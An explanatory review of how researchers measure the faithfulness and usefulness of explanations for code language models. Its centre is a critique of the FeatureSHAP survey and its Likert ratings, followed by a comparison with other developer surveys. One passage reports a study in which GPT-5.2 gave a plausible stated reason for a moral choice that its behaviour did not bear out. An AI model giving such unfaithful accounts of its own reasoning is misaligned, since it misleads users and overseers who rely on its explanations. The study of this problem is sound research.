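# Human ratings of the faithfulness and usefulness of model explanations

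## What are faithfulness and usefulness, and what is a Likert rating?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to account for what AI models do. The field is older than large language models, but its problem is easy to see in them. These systems turn text into text using billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can simply read the reasons for an output off those numbers. In this field, an explanation is an account of why a model gave a certain output. Some explanations are written reasons, while others highlight certain words in the model's input.

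People who build methods for producing explanations often evaluate the explanations by asking software developers or other researchers to rate some of them, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The raters often judge faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and usefulness, which is how much an explanation helps a person do a task.

### A highlighted prompt

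In a simple case, a developer types a prompt, an instruction in ordinary English, and a model returns code. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that contains a description of the task, a constraint on upper and lower case, a definition of which letters count as vowels, and one last requirement. The paper's method, FeatureSHAP, shades each part according to its influence on the code, with darker shades for more influence. The last requirement gets almost no shading. Vitale and colleagues point out that the model may have ignored the requirement, in which case the code may have a fault, or that it may have been going to meet the requirement anyway, in which case the developer could have left it out.

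Researchers call this kind of explanation a feature attribution. It scores each part of the input (each "feature") by its influence on the output. To calculate the scores, FeatureSHAP splits the prompt into parts that a developer would recognise, deletes the parts in many combinations, runs the model on each shortened prompt, and measures how closely the new code resembles the original. A part gets a high score if removing it changes the code a lot, on average, across the combinations. The scores add up to 1, and in another published example, two parts of the prompt together accounted for about 78% of the total.

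The averaging rule comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings according to what each member adds to every possible smaller team. Using large parts reduces the number of runs. A prompt of 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) has 2^200 possible combinations, while the same prompt split into eight parts has 2^8, or 256.

### Three properties that come apart

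*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a study of trust among laypeople and experts, gives a more concrete definition for highlights, which are faithful if the features with the top scores are important to the prediction and those with the bottom scores are less so. Both definitions describe a relation between an explanation and a model, so faithfulness does not depend on whether anyone reads the explanation. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the process behind an output and so loses information, as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues. According to that paper, a determined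 critic can therefore always find some input on which the explanation and the process differ.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful, so it depends on who reads the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical diagnosis. A layperson may find an explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning.

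Usefulness varies with the person and the task. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it "utility" and describes it as whether the explanation helps users reach their goal, for instance by making more accurate decisions. To measure it, researchers have to give people a task and see how well they do it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, cite the view that a good explanation should be relatively faithful, understandable, and useful for the user's goals. An explanation can easily have one of these qualities and lack another.

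An explanation can be faithful and still look wrong. In *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026), researchers gave code models real Python files, cut off where the body of a function should begin. When the human author had written working code there, the models wrongly left a placeholder 7.1% of the time if the file had an unfinished function above that point, and 0.5% of the time if it did not. An unfinished function further down, which the models could not see, made little difference (0.9%). So for many of the placeholders that followed an unfinished function, an explanation that faithfully highlighted the cause would highlight unrelated code above the task. A developer who expected the cause to be in the task description would probably think the highlight was a mistake.

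Such mismatches seem to be common in programming. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023), Kou, Chen and colleagues had experienced programmers mark the words they considered essential in 1,138 short programming tasks. The programmers marked about 7 words in 30. The researchers then used twelve methods to compute which words six models had relied on, and found a consistent mismatch with all of them. The models were GPT-4 and older, smaller ones, so the size of the gap may have changed since. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) suggests another reason why highlights can look odd. When the researchers renamed variables and functions, models did worse on the code, and they did worst when the new names were misleading. A programmer knows that consistent renaming doesn't change what a program does, and so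 may discount a highlight on a name even though the model did depend on it.

An odd-looking explanation is hard to interpret. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that judges whether a film review is positive, with an explanation that highlights "the" and "a" but not "awesome" and "great". The explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model has picked up a meaningless pattern from its training data.

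The opposite case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous because nothing prompts the reader to doubt it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on and wrote that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". That reason is plausible, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

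Cases like this are a minority. Mayne and colleagues had five other models use such explanations to predict what 18 models would do on slightly altered questions. Depending on the model, 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, but overall the explanations cut the predictors' errors by 11 to 37%. Still, the example shows that a plausible explanation isn't necessarily faithful, and making it more plausible may not help. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain a decision by editing the input so that the decision would change. One way of prompting them produced smaller edits that agreed better with human reasons but were less faithful, because they were worse at changing the models' own decisions.

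A faithful explanation can also be useless. Suppose FeatureSHAP had scored the vowel prompt token by token and every score was right. The developer would see faint colour scattered over dozens of word fragments and learn little about which instruction had mattered, which is why Vitale and colleagues grouped the tokens. A user may also want to know whether a model's answer drew on the documents supplied with the question. Sun found that highly faithful highlights were not necessarily good indicators of this.

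In principle, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who trust the model more when it highlights words will make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

### What people say about an explanation

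A survey by itself measures only perceived faithfulness and perceived usefulness, which are how faithful and how helpful people say an explanation is. A developer may give a highlight full marks for faithfulness even though the model relied on something else. A developer may also report that the highlights helped but still accept as many faulty functions as before.

Perceived faithfulness is close to plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only plausibility. The two concepts are still worth separating, because someone can find a written reason convincing as an argument for the model's answer but doubt that the model reached the answer that way.

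### Perturbation tests

The usual way to measure faithfulness without asking anybody is a perturbation test, in which researchers change or remove part of the input and observe whether the output changes. If an explanation gives a phrase a high score, deleting the phrase ought to make a difference. Two common measures put numbers on this. Let s be the probability that the model gives to its original answer:

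- comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input without the highlighted words)
- sufficiency = s(full input) − s(highlighted words alone)

A faithful highlight should have a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the probability of the model's prediction falls a lot when the highlighted words are deleted, and a low sufficiency score, meaning that it falls little when only those words are kept. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a short review, "This movie is great. I love it." If, to use invented numbers, a model calls it positive with a probability of 0.95 and the explanation highlights only "great", the probability with "great" alone might be 0.93, which gives an excellent sufficiency score of 0.02. But with "great" deleted, the word "love" is still there, so the probability might fall only to 0.90, which gives a poor comprehensiveness score of 0.05. Shanklin and colleagues show that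 the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. What a researcher means by calling a method faithful therefore depends on the test they chose.

Perturbation tests have other weaknesses. Deleting words can leave text ungrammatical or senseless, and the model may change its answer for that reason alone. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that large language models sometimes give the same verdict on a text after every word that carries sentiment has been removed, apparently because they fall back on what they learned in training, and that they can give different outputs to an identical prompt from one run to the next. The tests are also somewhat circular, since, as Lyu and colleagues observe, they in effect treat explanations computed by perturbation as the truth against which to judge other kinds. FeatureSHAP computes its explanations this way, so it presumably starts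 with an advantage. The results should therefore be read with care, but the tests still have the main attraction of examining the model's behaviour rather than a reader's impression of it.

### Likert items and Likert scales

Surveys usually measure perceived faithfulness and usefulness with a format that the psychologist Rensis Likert introduced in 1932 to study attitudes. A Likert item is one statement or question with an ordered set of answers. There were originally five, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but seven are also common. A Likert scale is several such items about the same property, whose answers the researcher combines into one score. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) reproduces part of a scale for trust in robots, including the statements "Most robots make poor teammates" and "Most robots are pleasant towards people", each with seven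 possible answers.

In everyday use, "a five-point Likert scale" often means a single question with five possible answers. Schrum and colleagues object to this usage. The answer to a single question contains a good deal of error, from a misread word or a moment's inattention, and these errors tend to average out over several questions. A single question also tends to measure only one part of a complicated attitude. Trust in a robot, for example, may involve its precision, its decisions and its manner.

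The answers on a Likert scale are ordered categories, and their numbers are only labels. Someone who answers 4 agrees more than someone who answers 3, but the numbers don't measure how much more, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. Syiem and Velloso (2026) note in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that relabeling the five answers A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, would lose no information.

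Switching to the second set of labels can change which highlight has the higher average. Suppose two developers both rate one highlight 3, but one rates another highlight 1 and the other rates it 4. On the usual labels, the first highlight has the higher average, 3 to 2.5. On the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the same answers average 7 for the first highlight and 8.5 for the second. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that statistical methods for measured distances do not suit single items. Researchers have disputed for nearly a century whether a score summed over a whole Likert scale may count as a measurement.

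### Why researchers ask people at all

Surveys are useful despite these difficulties because automatic tests, such as perturbation tests, need no participants and so cannot show whether people understand an explanation or want one. Vitale and colleagues ran a perturbation test on FeatureSHAP. They added irrelevant sentences to prompts, such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive" in a request for a sorting function. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, which showed that the sentence had no effect. FeatureSHAP gave these sentences an average score between 0.010 and 0.049, depending on the model and task, while scores assigned at random averaged 0.16 to 0.19.

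This result is good but limited. FeatureSHAP rarely gives credit to a sentence that had no effect, but it might still rank the other parts of the prompt badly, and a developer might not know what to do with the shading. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work in which developers often felt that existing explanation methods did not match their own reasoning. Researchers have to ask people for such opinions, and a Likert item is a quick way to ask, since an average person answers one in two or three seconds, according to Schrum and colleagues. Vitale and colleagues therefore showed FeatureSHAP's highlights to 37 people and asked them for ratings.

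## How does a survey turn an explanation into faithfulness and usefulness scores?

The 37 people who rated FeatureSHAP saw six finished highlights. Vitale and colleagues made several choices in calculating each highlight, and those choices affect what the ratings mean. A respondent who dislikes a highlight may be objecting to what the model did, to how the researchers divided the prompt, or to how they compared two pieces of code.

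The study appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and a revised version appeared in a software engineering journal in 2026. The revision added more tests of the method but did not change the survey. The study covers code generation, in which a model generates a Python function from an English description, and code summarisation, in which a model generates a short description of a Python function.

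### From a prompt to percentages

FeatureSHAP begins by splitting the input into parts. For code, a parser (a program that analyzes the grammatical structure of code) separates the line that names the function from the statements below it. English prompts lack such clear boundaries, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, split them. They gave it three examples, told it to copy the text exactly, and checked that the pieces together matched the original prompt. In one of the examples, a request for a function that searches data files is split into nine pieces. One piece makes the search case-sensitive, another specifies what to return if nothing is found, and two are only lead-ins, such as "Note that:".

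Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a prompt differently can change the scores, so they tested the splitter, GPT-4.1-mini. When they ran it ten times on each prompt, the most common split came up in about 86% of runs on average. All ten runs agreed for at least half of the prompts, but in the worst case the most common split came up in just two. One of the researchers also split 400 prompts by hand. On a standard measure of disagreement that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1-mini's splits scored 0.12 against the handmade ones, while cutting at the end of each sentence scored 0.26. The parts used in the survey were therefore probably sensible, at least by the standards of the researcher who made the handmade splits.

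After each deletion, FeatureSHAP scores how similar the new output is to the original, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. For code, it uses CodeBLEU, which combines overlap in wording with similarity in grammatical structure and in how data moves through the program. The researchers rejected a simpler comparison, whether the code passes its tests, because the original and the new code may both fail and would then look the same.

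CodeBLEU measures how much of the code changed, which can differ from how much the change matters. A requirement to ignore letter case might account for one short call in a thirty-line function. Removing the requirement would make the function wrong for its user but barely change the code, so the requirement would get a pale highlight. The highlight would accurately show how much code depended on the requirement, but a developer could easily take it to mean that the model had neglected something important.

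The last step turns the similarities into scores. Suppose a prompt has only two parts, a task description (A) and a constraint (B), and the model's output has these similarities to the original:

| Parts left in the prompt | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Adding A to an empty prompt raises the similarity by 0.6, and adding A to a prompt that already contains B raises it by 0.7. The Shapley value of A is the average of these two gains. B's gains are 0.2 and 0.3.

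- A = ½ × [(0.7 − 0.1) + (1.0 − 0.3)] = 0.65
- B = ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (1.0 − 0.7)] = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.90, the difference between the empty prompt (0.1) and the full one (1.0). Dividing each value by 0.90 gives 72% for A and 28% for B. Respondents saw percentages like these.

Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, a review of methods in the field, give the general rule. In slightly simplified notation, the value of part i is

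φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, S stands in turn for every set of parts that does not include i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the similarity when the prompt contains only the parts in S. The fraction is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the parts in S would come before i if the parts were added to the prompt one at a time in random order. With two parts, each weight is ½, as in the example.

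Turning the values into percentages hides how large they were. Suppose the model writes nearly the same code whatever the prompt contains, so that the four similarities are 0.91, 0.97, 0.93 and 1.0. The values of A and B are then only 0.065 and 0.025, a tenth of what they were, but the percentages are still 72 and 28. A dark highlight therefore means only that a part mattered more than the other parts, and it may still have had little effect on the code.

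A full calculation for eight parts needs 256 combinations, so the researchers set the sampling to its minimum and used only what they call the essential combinations. In TokenSHAP, the earlier token-by-token method on which they built FeatureSHAP, these are the combinations with exactly one part missing. In code generation, FeatureSHAP used about seven combinations per prompt, compared with about 142 for TokenSHAP, and an explanation of GPT-4.1-nano's code cost about $0.002 instead of $0.015.

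Deleting one part at a time usually approximates the full calculation reasonably well. In the example above, scoring each part by the drop in similarity when only that part is deleted would give 70% and 30%. The approximation fails when two parts duplicate each other. If a prompt states a requirement twice, the model still follows it when either copy is deleted, so neither copy appears to matter. The full calculation would also include prompts with both copies missing, and would divide the credit between the two copies. Real prompts often contain such repetition, for instance when they describe a result in a sentence and again in a list of outputs. A respondent who thought a repeated requirement deserved a darker highlight might well have been right.

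### What the noise test can show

In their noise test, Vitale and colleagues added irrelevant text to inputs and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. In one version, the text was a nonsense sentence, such as one about zebras. In a harder version, the text came from another input in the same collection, so a prompt about editing text might also contain an instruction to implement binary search.

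For GPT-4.1-nano, the model whose outputs appeared in the survey, the added text received these average shares of the credit (lower is better):

| Added text | Task | Cases kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | Random scores | GPT-5-mini's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Code generation | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.180 | – |
| Nonsense | Code summarisation | 217 | 0.034 | 0.097 | 0.181 | – |
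| From another input | Code generation | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.163 | 0.014 |
| From another input | Code summarisation | 148 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.190 | 0.031 |

FeatureSHAP did better than TokenSHAP and random scores in all of these comparisons, and also with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of models that anyone can download. In at least half of the cases, FeatureSHAP gave the added text a score of exactly zero.

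Part of the result follows from the arithmetic, however. *llmSHAP* (2025), a paper on a similar method, formally sets out the rule that a part that changes nothing in any combination, called a "null player", gets a Shapley value of zero. The researchers kept only the cases in which the added text had not changed the output, so it met this condition for the complete input. If FeatureSHAP deletes only one part at a time, it tests the effect of removing the added text only from the complete input, and a score near zero is almost automatic. The test is harder if FeatureSHAP uses every combination, because a sentence that makes no difference to a full prompt might still make a difference to a shortened one. The FeatureSHAP paper describes exact calculations for this test, with inputs of more than 12 parts left out to make them feasible, but it also describes the minimal sampling as the general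 setting, and how demanding the test was depends on which of these applied.

The last column of the table covers GPT-5-mini, which read the input and output and estimated how much each part had contributed, without running any experiments on GPT-4.1-nano. Its average in code generation was lower than FeatureSHAP's, but not significantly. In summarisation its average was also slightly lower, but FeatureSHAP gave scores at or near zero more often, and the statistical test favoured FeatureSHAP. With the Qwen models, FeatureSHAP was significantly better in five of six comparisons.

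Vitale and colleagues explain GPT-5-mini's success by its ability to notice text that doesn't belong with the rest. That is a fair point in FeatureSHAP's favour, since its scores do come from the model's behaviour. It also means that a good score on the test doesn't prove faithfulness, because a reader who knows nothing about what influenced the model can do well by spotting the part that looks out of place.

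The test also doesn't show whether the real parts are in the right order. Suppose three real parts of a prompt should get 60%, 30% and 10% of the credit, and an added sentence should get none. A method that gave the real parts 10%, 30% and 60%, and the added sentence nothing, would still pass perfectly. The researchers tested only the added text because they couldn't be sure of the correct score for any other part, and they describe a low score for irrelevant text as necessary but not sufficient.

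The cases they kept are also unusual. Of the 1,140 code-generation prompts, only 127 passed the filter for GPT-4.1-nano with a nonsense sentence, and only 54 with text from another prompt. Requiring an exact match was sensible, but it doesn't show how well FeatureSHAP scores a sentence that slightly distracts the model, which is probably more common.

### Six highlights and seven questions

The researchers picked three code-generation examples and three summarisation examples for the survey. They sorted each collection by the number of parts in the input and took the examples one quarter, halfway and three quarters of the way up. They used only six so that people would not get tired and answer carelessly. They chose GPT-4.1-nano to produce all six outputs because developers could select it in GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant.

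Choosing examples by length was a fair way to avoid picking flattering ones, and it gave some variety in input size, but it did not ensure variety in the quality of the explanations or outputs. The researchers deliberately ignored whether GPT-4.1-nano's answers were correct, since an explanation of a wrong answer can still be accurate. That reasoning works for faithfulness but less well for usefulness, because one of the questions was about accepting or rejecting the output, and the design did not guarantee that any of the six outputs deserved rejection.

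Each respondent saw the input, the output, and a percentage for each part of the input, with stronger colours for higher percentages. In one example, the input was a function called "create_instance", which asks a cloud service to start a virtual computer, stores the name of the operation, and waits for it to finish. The model summarised it as "Creates a new compute instance and waits for the operation to complete." Vitale and colleagues' picture of the questionnaire shows that the line with the function's name got 45.53% of the credit and the line that stored the name of the operation got 0.00%.

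Seven questions followed each example. For the summarisation examples, they were in substance:

| | Question | Answer | Used to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Do you agree that the most strongly highlighted parts are the most important ones behind the summary? | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Faithfulness |
| Q2 | If you answered less than 4, how would you have highlighted the parts instead? | Written | – |
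| Q3 | How much did the highlighting help you understand the output? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) | Usefulness |
| Q4 | Did it help you determine whether the summary matches the code? | 1 to 5 | Usefulness |
| Q5 | Would it help you accept, modify or reject the summary? | 1 to 5 | Usefulness |
| Q6 | Why did you give that answer to Q5? | Written | – |
| Q7 | Do you have any other comments? | Written | – |

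The faithfulness score depends on one Likert item per example. The usefulness score draws on three items, which cover understanding an output, checking it and deciding what to do with it. A highlight could help with one of these and not the others. For example, it might show someone where a code summary came from, but they might still have to read the code line by line to find out whether the summary was right. It is unclear whether answers to such different questions belong in one score, which is a problem for the analysis.

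Q2 was potentially the most informative question. If a respondent wrote that part 3 should have ranked above part 1, the researchers could have checked that claim about the model by deleting each part and comparing the outputs. They quote some of the written comments but do not report the respondents' alternative rankings.

### Who answered and what they answered

The respondents came from the researchers' academic network and had to be familiar with AI coding tools and able to assess explanations critically. Of the 37, 18 were PhD students, 8 were master's students, 7 worked in industry, 2 were assistant professors, 1 was a postdoctoral researcher and 1 was a bachelor's student. Vitale and colleagues call them "practitioners" and, in one place, professionals who regularly use language models in their daily programming. That description has some basis, since many PhD students in software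 engineering program every day. But 27 of the 37 were students, which someone who read only the paper's summary would probably not expect.

The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness in both tasks. The middle half of the ratings mostly lay between 3 and 5, with a slightly wider spread in code generation, especially for usefulness. So a typical respondent agreed with the highlighting, but a substantial minority did not. Where the middle half started at 3, at least a quarter of the ratings were 3 or lower.

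The results also varied by example. In code generation, the first and third examples scored well on both faithfulness and usefulness, although respondents were more divided about the first one's usefulness. The second example had a median faithfulness score of only 3, so at least 19 of the 37 respondents rated that highlight 3 or lower. In Q2, the researchers treated anything below 4 as disagreement. By that standard, most respondents did not accept that the strongest highlights marked the most important parts.

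In summarisation, ratings for the first example centred on 4, and the third had medians of 4 with a few low outliers. For the second, the paper gives a median faithfulness rating of 4 in one passage and appears to give 3 in another. It also lists this example and the second code generation example as exceptions to the usual median usefulness rating of 4.

With one weak example in three, or perhaps two in six, the overall median of 4 depends a good deal on which examples the survey happened to include. Three examples per task are too few to tell how often FeatureSHAP produces a highlight that most people reject, or why. The second code-generation highlight may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown that GPT-4.1-nano relied on something the respondents considered unimportant, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

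Vitale and colleagues also report no significant difference between the faithfulness and usefulness ratings of the same example, and infer that people found the faithful explanations directly useful. Similar ratings are weak evidence for this, because two sets of ratings can have the same median even if the people who gave high marks for one property gave low marks for the other. Even if the same people gave high marks for both, they may have answered every question based on whether they liked the highlight as a whole.

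The written comments were mostly favourable. People said the highlighting drew their attention to the important parts of a request and helped them trace a summary back to the code. Some made specific plans. One respondent noticed that GPT-4.1-nano had put less weight on the code for regular expressions (patterns for searching text) than on other parts, and so intended to improve the prompt. The researchers had hoped for this kind of use, but it is worthwhile only if the weights are right.

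Other comments were critical. One respondent wrote that the highlighting "sometimes misses key requirements", and another that it did not accurately reflect the importance of each part of the code. A third warned that the highlighting might lead developers to accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the rest. Vitale and colleagues answer that they do not want developers to accept outputs automatically and that explanations are "decision aids, not … decision replacements". That intention is right, but the respondent was describing a likely effect, and the survey could not measure how often it would occur.

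Some respondents praised the highlighting for information it did not contain, and presumably gave good ratings at least partly for that reason. FeatureSHAP gives each part of the prompt one score for its influence on the whole output, without connecting it to any particular line. Yet one respondent approved of the way the highlighting "clearly maps requirements to code sections", while another suggested adding such a connection. Someone else found that the highlighting helped to show whether the model had "tackled all the requirements in the prompt". The scores cannot show this, because a requirement can get a high score and still lead to faulty code, or get a low score because the model would have met it anyway.

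The researchers interpret the criticisms as occasional mismatches between human perception and FeatureSHAP's scores. They add that even these mismatches made the model more transparent, because people used them to think about where its focus differed from what they expected. That may be true of some respondents, but if the researchers count agreement as evidence of faithfulness and disagreement as evidence of transparency, it is hard to see what comment would have counted against the method.

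### Faithfulness and agreement

Vitale and colleagues define faithfulness as whether the scores accurately reflect the true influence of each part of the input on the output. They measured it by asking participants whether the highest-scoring parts matched their own view of what was important, so the ratings measure agreement with the participants rather than influence on the model's output.

Q1 refers to what the model's summary was based on, so a careful respondent may have tried to work out what GPT-4.1-nano had relied on. But respondents had only the code, the summary and the highlighting whose accuracy was in question, and they could not delete a line and run the model again. Whether people can judge faithfulness with so little information would need testing, but a respondent's natural approach is to consider which lines they would have needed to summarise the code themselves. One favourable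 commenter openly took this approach, praising a highlight because "the parts that are given the greatest consideration are precisely the important ones".

The "create_instance" example shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. Most programmers would expect the function's name to matter, since the summary almost repeats it. Suppose the model actually took the word "creates" from the request to the cloud service and would have written the same summary under any function name. A highlight on the name would then be unfaithful, but respondents would probably still give it a 4 or a 5, and some would give a lower score to a faithful highlight on the request. In the previous section's terms, Q1 therefore measures plausibility, or at best perceived faithfulness.

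Q1 is also narrower than the definition, because it covers only the most strongly highlighted parts of the input rather than every part. A respondent could give a 5 to a highlight that had the top part right and the others in the wrong order. The noise test checks only that an irrelevant part ends up near the bottom. Neither compares the order of the real parts with what the model does when those parts are missing.

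FeatureSHAP's method is better evidence of its faithfulness than its survey ratings are. Its scores come from experiments on the model itself. With a sensible split of the input and enough combinations of parts, they should reflect how much the output depends on each part, as far as the similarity measure can detect. The survey adds little to this evidence, because deleting the darkest part of a highlight would have changed the output just as much if all 37 respondents had disagreed with the highlight.

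The researchers acknowledge much of this in the study's limitations, where they note that their assessments rely on practitioners' perception instead of a known correct explanation, and that they cannot claim that FeatureSHAP's results match the models' internal decision-making. Other parts of the paper are less cautious. In the summary, they say the survey shows that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners interpret outputs better and make more informed decisions. The survey shows only that respondents said it did or would help, since nobody compared their decisions with and without the highlights.

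Vitale and colleagues cite the review by Marcinkevičs and Vogt as a framework that distinguishes faithfulness from usefulness, but the review lists faithfulness and not usefulness among the desirable properties of an explanation method. Marcinkevičs and Vogt take the list from an earlier survey of the field. The other properties are consistency and stability, comprehensibility, certainty and novelty, and representativeness. Comprehensibility is the closest to usefulness. It means that the person receiving an explanation can easily understand it, but someone can understand an explanation without having any use for it.

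The review also defines faithfulness differently from the survey. Its definition applies to methods that build a simpler model to stand in for the original. Such a method is faithful if the two models' predictions agree as much as possible, and researchers can calculate this agreement without human participants. The review contains no survey questions, so Q1 and Q3 to Q5 are best seen as the researchers' own questions, unsupported by an established questionnaire.

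Another part of the review would have been more helpful for designing the study. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe three kinds of evaluation, following the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. An evaluation can use a mathematical stand-in for quality and no people, as the noise test does. It can have ordinary people do a simplified task, or it can have experts do the real one. Marcinkevičs and Vogt consider the last kind the strongest if researchers carry it out properly. In their example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of a system that comes with explanations, and the researchers compare the doctors' performance with a reasonable baseline. The FeatureSHAP survey used realistic material and respondents with relevant expertise, but it had no baseline, and the respondents only gave their opinion of the highlights instead of using them for a task.

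The ratings are hard to interpret even as opinions because the survey had no baseline. Every highlight came from FeatureSHAP, so we don't know how the same people would have rated highlights from another source. A median of 4 would be impressive if random highlighting got a 2, but it would mean very little if random highlighting got a 3.5, which is possible for short inputs where most parts look relevant. The noise test already included random scores, so the survey could have used a few highlights made from those as a baseline.

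## What have other surveys of developers and researchers asked and found?

The people who rated FeatureSHAP's highlights had nothing to compare them with and no way to check them. Some other surveys of people who build or study software included a comparison, and some let respondents check at least part of what they rated. The results of these surveys are more mixed than you would expect from the FeatureSHAP medians.

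### Explaining a model and explaining a fault

The survey most like FeatureSHAP's is about CodeQ, a method that looks for the tokens behind each piece of a model's output. CodeQ starts with an empty input and adds back one token at a time, always choosing the token that most raises the probability of the output, until the model makes its original prediction again. The chosen tokens form a "rationale", and CodeQ sorts them into programming categories such as loops or punctuation. In *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026) showed 37 people ten outputs from two small code models. The respondents marked the tokens they thought were responsible for an output, then saw CodeQ's rationale and rated how much they agreed with it.

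*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) tested ASTrust, which displays a model's confidence. A language model gives a probability to every token it writes. ASTrust combines these probabilities over larger units of code, such as a function's list of parameters, and shows them on a tree of the program's grammatical structure. This is an explanation only in a loose sense, because it shows where the model was unsure, not why it wrote the code.

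*WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) explains models that read the body of a function and predict its name. It looks for the smallest piece of code that produces the prediction by itself and whose removal changes the prediction. For a function that the model named "addItem", this piece was a single call to "add". Wang, Wang and Wang then searched the training data for functions with similar pieces and showed these functions to 32 data scientists as the likely source of the prediction.

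In two further surveys, language models explained software faults rather than their own behaviour. Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models*, used Llama 3 to explain failures in GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases code. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, built AI agents on GPT-5.4 to investigate failed overnight tests at Westermo, a company that makes network devices.

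| Survey | Respondents | What they rated | Question, in substance | Scale | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khati and colleagues (CodeQ) | 15 researchers, 22 students | Tokens behind a model's output | Do you agree with the rationale? | 5 points | 53.6% agreed for code completion, 62% for test generation | None |
| Palacio and colleagues (ASTrust) | 24 people familiar with AI coding tools | The model's confidence in parts of the code | How useful was this for interpreting the model's decisions? | 3 options | "Useful": 39% and 42% for two kinds of tree, 50% for a plain row of tokens | Plain row of tokens; no explanation |
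| Wang and colleagues (WheaCha) | 32 data scientists | Training examples behind a prediction | Are the explanations accurate? | 5 points | Mean 4.5, against 1.8 for the baseline | Examples chosen by a simpler method |
| Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues | 31 developers | Written explanation of a failed run | Is the explanation helpful? | 5 points | 80.3% agreement | None |
| Jansson and colleagues | 6 practitioners at one company | Report on the cause of a failed test | Is the report correct, clear, useful and so on? | Agreement scale | Median usefulness favoured one design by 1.5 points in one case and the other by 2 points in the other case | Two agent designs |

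The difference between explaining a model and explaining a fault matters because a developer can check an explanation of a fault. Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues showed the log of each failed run next to its explanation, so respondents could see whether the explanation matched the recorded errors. One respondent noted that a developer can also try the recommended fix and see whether the failure goes away. Respondents therefore had some evidence when they agreed, in 78.4% of the ratings, that an explanation "accurately diagnoses the run failure".

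They did not have all the evidence, though, because a log records what happened, but the cause may lie in the project's code or settings. The researchers also did not compare the ratings with the fixes that eventually worked. Jansson and colleagues had no established cause for their two failures either, and they describe their correctness ratings as practitioners' perceptions. The practitioners worried that a plausible but wrong report would misdirect an investigation. One said that if the agent calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there."

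Respondents who rate an explanation of a model have less to check it against, since neither the code nor the output records what the model relied on. In the WheaCha questionnaire, respondents rated the statement that the system found training examples with a similar structure to the test example, which they could check by looking. They also rated the statement that, "given the similarity of the structure", the explanations were accurate, which they could not check. The average scores were nearly the same, 4.7 and 4.5. The wording invited people to infer accuracy from similarity, and the researchers had already told them that the technique finds the programs from which the model learned. The 4.5 therefore probably reflects the visible similarity. Testing whether those training examples caused the prediction would require retraining the model without them.

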